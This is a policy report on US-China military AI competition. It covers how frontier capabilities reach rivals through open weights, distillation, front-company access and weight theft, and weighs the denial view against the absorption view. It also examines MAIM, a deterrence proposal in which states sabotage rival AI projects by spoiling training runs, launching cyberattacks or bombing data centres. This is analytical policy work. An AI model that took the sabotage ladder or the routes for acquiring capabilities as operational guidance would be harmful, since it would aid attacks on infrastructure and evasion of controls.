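# US-China competition in military AI and the effect of leaked or borrowed frontier capabilities on strategic stability

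## Background: frontier models, military uses and strategic stability

The United States and China have the world's two largest military budgets, and both are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at $336 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Much of the AI that the two militaries want comes from private companies, which sell similar products to banks, hospitals and students. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in defence work. Analysts disagree about how far this shifts the military balance and whether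 it makes war between two nuclear-armed states more likely.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that a single model can write software, summarise documents, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job.

A frontier model is built on a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a process in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds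 of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses, with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Running the finished model also requires chips, and models that reason at length before they answer need more of them. The computing power used for both training and running models is usually called compute.

A model's finished weights are a computer file that is very expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A copy is of little use, though, without compute to run it. A military that obtained the world's best model but had only a few hundred chips could run it for some headquarters staff but not for a whole army.

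Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the safety report's estimate. A rich defence ministry could pay that (the Pentagon had about $140 billion for research, development and testing in 2025), but it would struggle to match the industry around the model. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that the largest cloud companies were spending several times that sum on AI infrastructure in 2025. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. OpenAI has a commercial interest in looking indispensable to governments, but small errors in the figures would not change the comparison. Companies can also spread the cost over millions of civilian customers,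 which a ministry cannot do.

China's leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also companies. A 2020 study cited by CBS News estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is old, and current spending may be far higher. Stanford University separately estimated that Chinese government funds put roughly $8 billion a year into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

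### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI is older than frontier models, and much of it is built for narrow tasks, such as picking out a vehicle in aerial video or guiding a weapon in the last seconds of flight. Frontier models add the ability to work with language, computer code and plans. Pruet and colleagues note that the boundary between narrow and general systems is blurring as general models take over jobs that once needed specialised ones.

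The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017, according to Defense One (2026). AI is attractive for this work because satellites, drones and intercepts produce far more material than analysts can read. In cyber operations, a model that writes and examines code can help an attacker find a way into a network or help a defender close it. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's annual report to Congress, lists this use, along with answering questions to help commanders decide and tailoring synthetic text and images for propaganda.

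Planning software can answer a commander's questions, simulate how an enemy might deploy, compare courses of action and rehearse them in war games. Targeting means using sensor data to decide what to strike and with which weapon. AI targeting is no longer experimental. American intelligence agencies stated in their March 2026 threat assessment that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, Defense One reported. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as an example. Drones need AI to navigate, recognise objects and coordinate in swarms. Many of these functions need narrow software that runs on the aircraft, so advances in chatbots do not necessarily improve drones.

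### What the two militaries want

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, as the US defence secretary is now titled, set out the aim of an "AI-first" force in a memorandum to senior commanders. The Department of War (2026) wants its users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Its seven lead projects include one that tests ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons, one that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes, and one that aims to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years".

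One of the seven, a platform called GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The War Department (2025) launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), a plan to add models from Elon Musk's xAI followed within weeks, and the first users gave the platform mixed reviews and had many questions.

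The memorandum tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. If the 30-day rule leaves American forces running much the same models that the public can buy, a rival who gains access to those models gets much the same software, and any lasting American advantage must come from elsewhere. The Department of War names computing power, capital markets and two decades of data from combat operations as possible sources of that advantage.

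After years of work on "informatized" warfare, in which networks carry information between units, the PLA is now moving to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI, big data and advanced computing are used throughout the force. Chinese strategists describe this goal as a change of era. By 2027, its centenary, the PLA is supposed to be developing the two kinds of warfare in parallel. Yuan identifies 2035 as an important milestone for China's defence modernisation, with intelligentization among its pillars, and by 2049 China wants a "world-class" military. The Pentagon interprets the 2027 goal as the ability to fight and win a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

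The PLA's core operational concept, "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", illustrates what intelligentized warfare would look like. A network of sensors and command posts would use AI to find weak points in how US forces operate and direct forces against them from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace at once. According to the Department of War, the PLA was still developing the theory and doctrine for this at the end of 2024. Chinese analysts hope that AI will let China overtake the United States "on the curve". Yuan judges that China has not yet done so in military AI but is closing the gap fast.

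Beijing relies on a policy called military-civil fusion to bring commercial AI into the military. The policy uses research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks to steer the work of companies and universities towards military needs. A model that reaches a Chinese university or company, by whatever path, could therefore also reach the PLA.

### Four routes from an American developer to a rival

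Open-weight release is the simplest route. A developer publishes a model's weights, and anyone can download, alter and run the model. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them on their own machines.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way, without access to the stronger model's weights. This is a standard technique that companies also use on their own products. It can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000, excluding pre-training, on fine-tuning one of its models with another model's outputs.

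Hosted access through intermediaries applies to closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send requests over the internet. Users the developer would refuse can get access through a reseller or a front company. They can then use the model at full capability, but only while the connection lasts, and their requests pass through someone else's computers.

The last route is theft, either of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or of know-how such as training methods and chip designs. A thief who takes the weights has the model itself, not an imitation. Stolen know-how doesn't include a working model, but it helps the thief build the next one. Spies can take know-how from a network, and employees can take it with them in their heads.

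Capability is leaked when someone takes it against the owner's will, and borrowed when someone uses it because the owner released or sold it. Weight theft is a leak and downloading an open-weight model is borrowing, but distillation and hosted access can be either. A laboratory that distils an openly released model under a permissive licence is borrowing, while one that uses false accounts to copy a closed model in breach of its terms is profiting from a leak. Governments dispute which has occurred. Washington accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation in September 2026, and the Chinese embassy had called a similar charge in April "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

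The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better security at the developer helps prevent theft but has no effect on models the developer chooses to publish, and a ban on publishing would not stop theft.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chips determine how much a recipient can do with whatever it obtains by the four routes, but they are not a fifth route because they do not carry a model with them.

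### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first or escalate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that war can still happen in a stable relationship, but only because a government deliberately chooses it, not because it fears the other side is about to attack.

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons because a rival is building them.

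Suppose a country keeps twenty nuclear missiles, each on a truck that moves around its back roads, and its rival can find five of the trucks on any given day. If the rival attacks, the other fifteen missiles survive and destroy the rival's cities, so it does not attack. A strike on the trucks would be a counterforce attack, which aims to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they are used. Nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an attack is called a second strike.

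If the rival gets better satellites, and software that combines their images with intercepted radio signals, it can find eighteen of the missile trucks. Two missiles would survive a first strike, and missile defences might stop both. In a crisis, the owner of the trucks therefore has a reason to fire before losing them. The rival can work this out, so it has a reason to fire even sooner. Crisis stability is lost, even though neither government wants a war. Outside a crisis, the owner builds more trucks and the rival builds more satellites, so arms-race stability is lost too.

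The numbers are invented, but Horowitz describes the same mechanism for AI. Drones and algorithms that merge data from many sensors could track mobile launchers in near-real time, and sensors in narrow seas could give warning of passing missile submarines. Fear of being tracked can undermine stability whether or not the tracking would work. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry that AI-enabled American surveillance could expose China's launchers on land and at sea. China's stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that keeps to such a promise has only its second strike to deter a nuclear attack.

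Exposing launchers is one of several ways AI could add to nuclear risk. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also discusses AI in the systems that warn of an attack and carry a leader's orders, where a machine's error could start a war, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional forces with nuclear ones. If one satellite serves both kinds of force, an attack meant to blind the conventional side can look like the start of a nuclear strike. The US and Chinese governments addressed a small part of these risks in November 2024 with an agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

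### The questions on which opinion divides

Washington and Beijing give contradictory accounts of how much American AI capability reaches the Chinese military and by which routes. The amount matters because a few outdated models would change little.

Whether a better model makes a stronger force depends on absorption, a military's ability to turn technology it can obtain into capability that works in the field. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks absorption matters more than the technology, and compares a force that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. If he is right, access to frontier models matters less for either side than headlines about copying suggest.

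An AI lead might threaten a rival's ability to launch a nuclear second strike, and AI might make a crisis harder to control even if every launcher stays hidden. Pruet and colleagues think that much depends on how suddenly the benefits of a lead appear. In their view, a country that is behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting if the benefits come gradually, but waiting becomes the more dangerous choice if they are abrupt and decisive.

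Does denying a rival access to models and chips slow the competition, or speed it up by pushing the rival to build its own?

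## What access to frontier models is worth to a rival military: two views

The two views differ on what would happen if the PLA obtained a model as good as the best American one, along with enough chips to run it. Supporters of the denial view, among them American security officials, some AI companies and a number of think-tank analysts, expect that the PLA would become more dangerous within months, so they want Washington to keep such models out of its reach. Supporters of the absorption view, mostly scholars of how armed forces adopt new technology, expect that little would change for years. Both groups think AI matters in war, but they disagree about what the PLA lacks.

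### The argument for denial

The fullest public statement of the denial view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the two countries are nearly level. Combined with what other holders of the view have written, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models are dual-use: the skills that make a model worth buying are also worth having in a war.
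2. The PLA can get what China's AI companies build.
3. Copying a capability costs much less than discovering it.
4. Armed forces can put a new model's capabilities into the field quickly.
5. The United States and its allies control things that Chinese companies need in order to build or copy frontier models, above all advanced chips.
6. Therefore an unprotected American lead decays and the PLA benefits, while a protected lead can last and grow.

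Software security is the clearest example of dual use, because attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together on its own. Anthropic reports that the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built the model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a similar view. NonZero Newsletter quotes him calling AI models the "decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space" and reports that he wants tighter controls on chip exports.

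Anthropic also sees an indirect military benefit, because models that speed up research on semiconductors or advanced materials would turn a lead in AI into a lead in the technologies used in weapons.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on the link between Chinese companies and the PLA. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models, and PLA procurement records include requests for those models. If that is right, anything that slows the laboratories also slows the PLA. Anthropic gave a legal reason for the same worry in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), arguing that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services,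 regardless of what the people who run them prefer.

Copying a frontier model costs less than developing one because the developer has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. A company that trains its own model on the frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, avoids most of those failures. The NSA, CISA and FBI made this point in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and they also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

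Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leader releases a better model every January and a follower has a good copy by July. Even if the leader doubles its research budget, each new model will still be exclusive for only six months. If protection stretches the copying time to two years, the leader will have released two more generations by the time the follower has copied the first. This is why people who hold the denial view worry more about the speed of copying than about the size of the gap on any given day.

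According to Anthropic, China has talented researchers and plenty of energy and data, but lacks compute. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to more efficient methods, which make the same chips go further. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as models take over more of the research. Copying a frontier model also requires compute, because the copier still has to train a model on the outputs it has collected.

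Of the argument's claims, the one that armed forces can absorb new capabilities quickly has the least support. Anthropic says that a regime could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Without a claim like this, the rest of the argument would still show that American capability reaches China, but not that the PLA will get stronger soon.

### What its holders want governments and companies to do

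Anthropic wants the US government to spend more on catching chip smugglers and to close a gap in American export rules. The rules cover the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on chipmaking machines and their servicing. How well such controls work is disputed.

Anthropic proposes a law stating clearly that distillation is illegal when it involves fraudulent access. It also proposes making it easier for laboratories to share information with each other and with the government. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to detect suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

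AI companies can also refuse customers. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred firms majority-owned by companies from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those firms operate. OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, RTÉ reported, although some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

The same reasoning supports stronger security for model weights, since theft is the most complete form of copying. Yet the three areas of policy that Anthropic lists in its 2026 paper do not include security against theft. They are chips, distillation, and the export of American AI, which would deny Chinese companies customers abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former Pentagon official, says that AI companies everywhere, including Chinese ones,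 are probably under daily cyberattack, in some cases by state-backed thieves.

President Trump expressed this view after his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026. He put the American lead in AI at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies are accused of copying, so the policies it recommends would protect its revenue as well as the country. That is a reason to check its claims, but not to dismiss them. Anthropic also concedes that model intelligence, which it considers the most important part of the competition, is not sufficient, because China could make up for a weaker model by putting it to use faster. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from their records how many American chips the PLA uses or how far it has adopted military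 AI.

They and their CSET colleague Emelia Probasco go further in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises. They write that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. They add that deploying autonomous drones on a contested battlefield is harder than developing them. A supporter of the absorption view would agree with all of this and ask why a better model should then be the main worry.

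### The argument for absorption

The absorption view also has a simple structure:

1. AI adds to fighting power only in combination with other inputs: data from combat, integration with weapons and networks, testing, trained users, a doctrine that says how to fight with it, and commanders who trust it.
2. These inputs cannot replace one another, so the scarcest one sets the result.
3. For most armed forces, the model is not the scarcest input.
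4. A force has to build up the scarce inputs for itself, slowly, because nobody can download or distil them.
5. Therefore a better model adds little to a force that lacks the rest, and denying it the model costs it little.

A brigade might have software that recognises an enemy vehicle in drone video within one second, but the video takes ten minutes to cross its network. The officer who can order a strike does not trust the software, so he spends another five minutes checking the video himself. A new model that halved the recognition time would save half a second out of fifteen minutes, while a better network, or good reason for the officer to trust the software, would save minutes. An essay in The Cipher Brief applies the same reasoning to the American side, arguing that US forces need a certified, tested model built into their systems, not necessarily the best one available.

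In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposes adoption-capacity theory, a general account of why some states take up a new way of fighting and others do not. To adopt any innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an armed force that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A state that lacks the money can look for an alternative, such as an alliance with a state that has the new weapon. If the armed force cannot change, money does not help much, and the theory predicts that few states will adopt the innovation.

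Distillation, open-weight release and theft all reduce the cost of acquiring a frontier model, sometimes almost to nothing, but they don't reduce the organisational change needed to use it. So on Horowitz's theory, a copied model should spread faster through work that requires less reorganisation. A staff officer can start using a translation tool in an afternoon, but a force that lets software assign targets to its artillery has to rewrite procedures, retrain crews and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

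Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, which limits what the theory can forecast. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a measure of its rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size was the better measure. Neither helps much in comparing the PLA with the US armed forces, since both forces are old and enormous. Without an independent measure, analysts may infer after the fact that whoever adopted a technology had the capacity to do so.

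### Why war is a hard place for AI

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, explains why the other inputs are so scarce in war. He borrows from economists who break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as the identity of an object in a photograph. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and when one part of a process gets easier, the parts that go with it become more valuable. In Lindsay's example, software can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

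Companies have succeeded with AI where they could collect large amounts of representative data and agree on a goal. Both are scarce in war. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy hides and deliberately changes his methods. Governments, services and commanders argue about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay finds that combat meets few of the eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, which include clear feedback and a task that does not change quickly. He also argues that if AI makes war faster, it makes the task change faster too, which makes the AI less reliable.

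His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automatic shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. Designers would have to guess what enemy warheads and decoys looked like, the enemy could change them, and nobody could test the system realistically. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for repairs.

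Parnas wrote about an older kind of software, and Lindsay wrote before models could do long tasks on their own. His claim that current AI only automates prediction now looks too narrow. The difficulty about data holds up better, because a model cannot learn an enemy's wartime radar settings if the enemy has never switched them on. Lindsay also accepts that military AI works where the problem is stable and an organisation has built procedures around it, as in logistics, administration and much intelligence work. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) compares automation with gunpowder and aviation, which also needed wide changes around them before they transformed war.

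Commanders' trust is a separate problem. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, draws on Lindsay and on another political scientist, Joshua Rovner, for the idea that expectations of a technology outrun what armed forces can implement. He describes a cycle in which people first overestimate a system and stop checking it for errors. Later the system improves, but users who remember its failures trust it too little to use it. Expectations match performance only after this. Military adoption can also be slow; about a century passed between Robert Fulton's offer of a submarine to the British Admiralty and Germany's use of submarines in the First World War. Testing can build trust, but Horowitz notes that AI is hard to test fully in critical systems, and that this is a main obstacle to its adoption by American forces.

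### Diffusion through a whole economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, focuses on the economy that supports the armed forces. He studies diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to everyone who could use it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that adopted new technologies most widely, regardless of who introduced them. In his account, a broad base of engineers, trained through schools and technical associations, mattered more than a few brilliant laboratories.

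In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) treat AI in war as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The main gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armies and navies also took decades to adopt electricity for communications, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

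Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Some earlier work, including a 2018 article by Horowitz, instead expected such technologies to spread quickly from leaders to laggards, because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Supporters of the absorption view therefore differ in what they expect of China, and some think a laggard can catch up quickly.

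Ding thinks China is not well placed to do so. His *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) argues that China is much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions, and points to Chinese businesses' slow uptake of smart sensors and industrial software. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic in his newsletter ChinAI, adds that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. This evidence is about companies, and an army might behave differently because it can be ordered to adopt a technology. But Ding's working paper on military-civil fusion finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between the civilian and military sectors.

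In the same reply, ChinAI says Anthropic's claim about weeks comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ukrainian soldiers try new equipment in combat every day and report back at once. The PLA has no such war to learn from. If anything, the example suggests that a force absorbs new technology quickly once it has the other inputs, as the absorption view implies.

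Ding also acknowledges limits to his argument. In testimony to a congressional commission, Ding (2023) said that his approach was about long-term economic growth, and that assessments centred on innovation might be right for other sources of influence, such as prestige. He sees some validity in Anthropic's point about who gets a model like Mythos first, but doubts that such models help attackers more than defenders. He accepts that AI could break the historical pattern if it begins to improve itself. Horowitz says something similar in ChinaTalk. He argues that an AI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many military breakthroughs, perhaps in batteries or in materials that hide aircraft from radar, but that nobody can predict which or when.

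### Where the predictions differ

If the denial view is right, the PLA's capability should closely track the quality of Chinese models. A large improvement in the best Chinese model should reach PLA systems within months, and a shortage of chips should hold those systems back. The absorption view implies a looser connection. Two forces with the same model could perform very differently, and a force with last year's model and well-trained users could beat one with a newer model and untrained users. The denial view can also be tested on the United States. If access were the main obstacle, the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new commercial models would solve much of its problem.

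The two views are closest on cyber operations. Lindsay would expect AI to do well there because code is plentiful, an attack on a test system either works or fails, and a team can practise thousands of times without a war. A small unit can also use a hacking model without reorganising an army. So even someone who accepts the absorption view has reason to care who gets the best hacking model, while doubting that it would help much with an amphibious landing.

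The case for denial is stronger or weaker depending on which country absorbs new capabilities faster. If American forces got a capability 18 months before the PLA but took five years to field it, while the PLA took three, the PLA would have it in service six months earlier. Horowitz worries about this kind of outcome, in which American companies lead in research but the American government is slow to adopt what they make. Anthropic has a related fear, and it treats China's possible speed as a reason to protect the lead in models. If Ding is right that the United States is the better adopter, it would still have the stronger force when both countries had equal models, and denial would be less urgent.

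The case for chip controls also depends on how soon AI affects national power. Ding argues that if this takes ten years or more, the controls' long-term drawbacks, such as a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers, matter more relative to their benefits. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, those drawbacks might come too late to matter.

Both sides might also be wrong to treat the model as separate from the other inputs. A sufficiently good model could write the software that connects it to a weapon, generate practice data and run many of the tests. Its users might need less training because they could explain what they want in ordinary language. The more of this work models can do, the less scarce the other inputs become and the stronger the denial view is. In ChinAI, Ding responds by citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers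 built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to change their own jobs to designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding expects an army to find that kind of change much harder than three engineers did. He is probably right about the difficulty, but one small team's experience is weak evidence of how long the change would take, and later models may produce less output that needs cleaning up.

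## What would keep the rivalry stable: two views

People who want to deny China frontier models assume that a longer American lead makes the United States safer, but other writers doubt this. They argue that a government may attack while it still can if it expects its rival to gain overwhelming power from AI, so a commanding lead could cause the war the leader hoped to avoid. To prevent this, some of these writers want each side to stay able to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, while others want the leader to persuade its rival that it will not exploit the lead.

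Both groups are thinking mostly of systems more capable than today's frontier models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a person, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people at nearly all of them.

### Why a lead could provoke an attack

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the feared outcome as a decisive strategic advantage, in which a country gets its way in every field of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. It could then "trample" other states, meaning threaten their survival as independent countries. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could ever give anyone such an advantage.

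In their formal model, the weaker state can either attack before the leader's AI is ready, and lose *c* in the war, or wait. If it waits, it loses nothing if the leader leaves it alone, but loses *V*, which is larger than *c*, if the leader tramples it. If *p* is the probability of trampling, the weaker state does better to attack whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would do the weaker state 30 units of harm and being trampled by the leader would do it 100. The weaker state should then attack if it puts the chance of being trampled above 30 percent. To estimate that chance, it has to guess whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on track to get one, and whether the leader would abuse it. If it thinks each of these is 60 percent likely, given the ones before, the combined chance is about 22 percent and it waits. At 70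 percent each, the chance is about 34 percent and it attacks. Fairly small changes in a government's beliefs can therefore determine whether it attacks, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Leaders' beliefs can also be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever its true state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. Beijing may therefore mistake an American company's boast to investors for a US government plan.

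Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a frightened government, instead of attacking, might let more officers order a nuclear launch or build a "dead hand" system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either step would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, whichever country was ahead in AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

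The best-known proposal for managing this fear comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It works like this:

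1. Each state watches the other's AI projects. It tracks chips, computing power and data centres, and also what leading scientists are doing.
2. It looks for a bid for sole control of superintelligence. The clearest warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, without people.
3. If it sees one, it sabotages the project. It can begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or their power supply.
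4. The rival expects all this, so it has little reason to make the bid.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other. Under MAIM, by contrast, the sabotage comes before the dangerous system is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the saboteur need not be identifiable. A laboratory that expects somebody to ruin its training run has reason to hold back, even if it could never prove who did it.

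Hendrycks and Khoja also explain why the threat is plausible today. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. To bring order to this, the two governments would discuss which projects they found intolerable, agree on some means of inspection, and make clear which kinds of sabotage would come first. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one killed fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that only a missile could stop the work inside.

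### Where would the line be?

Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. It is much harder to say when a research programme has become a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that recursive self-improvement might run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

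Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation on its own, is usable as a red line because it differs from people using AI to help with research. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the US power grid.

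The power-grid example is less helpful than it looks because everyone would notice a blackout. A laboratory, by contrast, could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether the last human researcher still mattered. A vague threat can deter a state that knows roughly what it must not do, but it is less likely to deter one that thinks it is still doing ordinary research.

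### Could each side see enough?

MAIM also requires good intelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the two countries would be prone to both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project needlessly. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that used them far more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developer had relied on better algorithms rather than more hardware.

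Arnold also worries about speed and about the number of sites an intelligence service would have to watch. A government that suspects a breakthrough may decide that waiting for better evidence is too risky. A rival that expects this has a reason to act first.

The nuclear comparison is discouraging here too, because superintelligence would not leave airborne evidence as an atomic test does. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive particles that British and American weather aircraft collected on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials did not believe it until they saw more evidence.

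Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could misread its rival under any doctrine. But they also expect and want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage. If governments came to regard attacks on laboratories as ordinary self-defence, they would probably carry them out on thinner evidence, and bad intelligence would do more harm. Inspection might help if the two countries could agree on it before the first serious alarm.

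### Could sabotage stay limited?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr argues that MAIM would require governments to make a threat they could not carry out. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A believable threat would be worse, since each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and stand ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. He and two colleagues called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

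Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would start small. Spoiling a training run would warn the rival that it has gone too far and leave time to talk. If the rival carries on and refuses all inspection, it has shown its intentions, and other states can consider harsher steps. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

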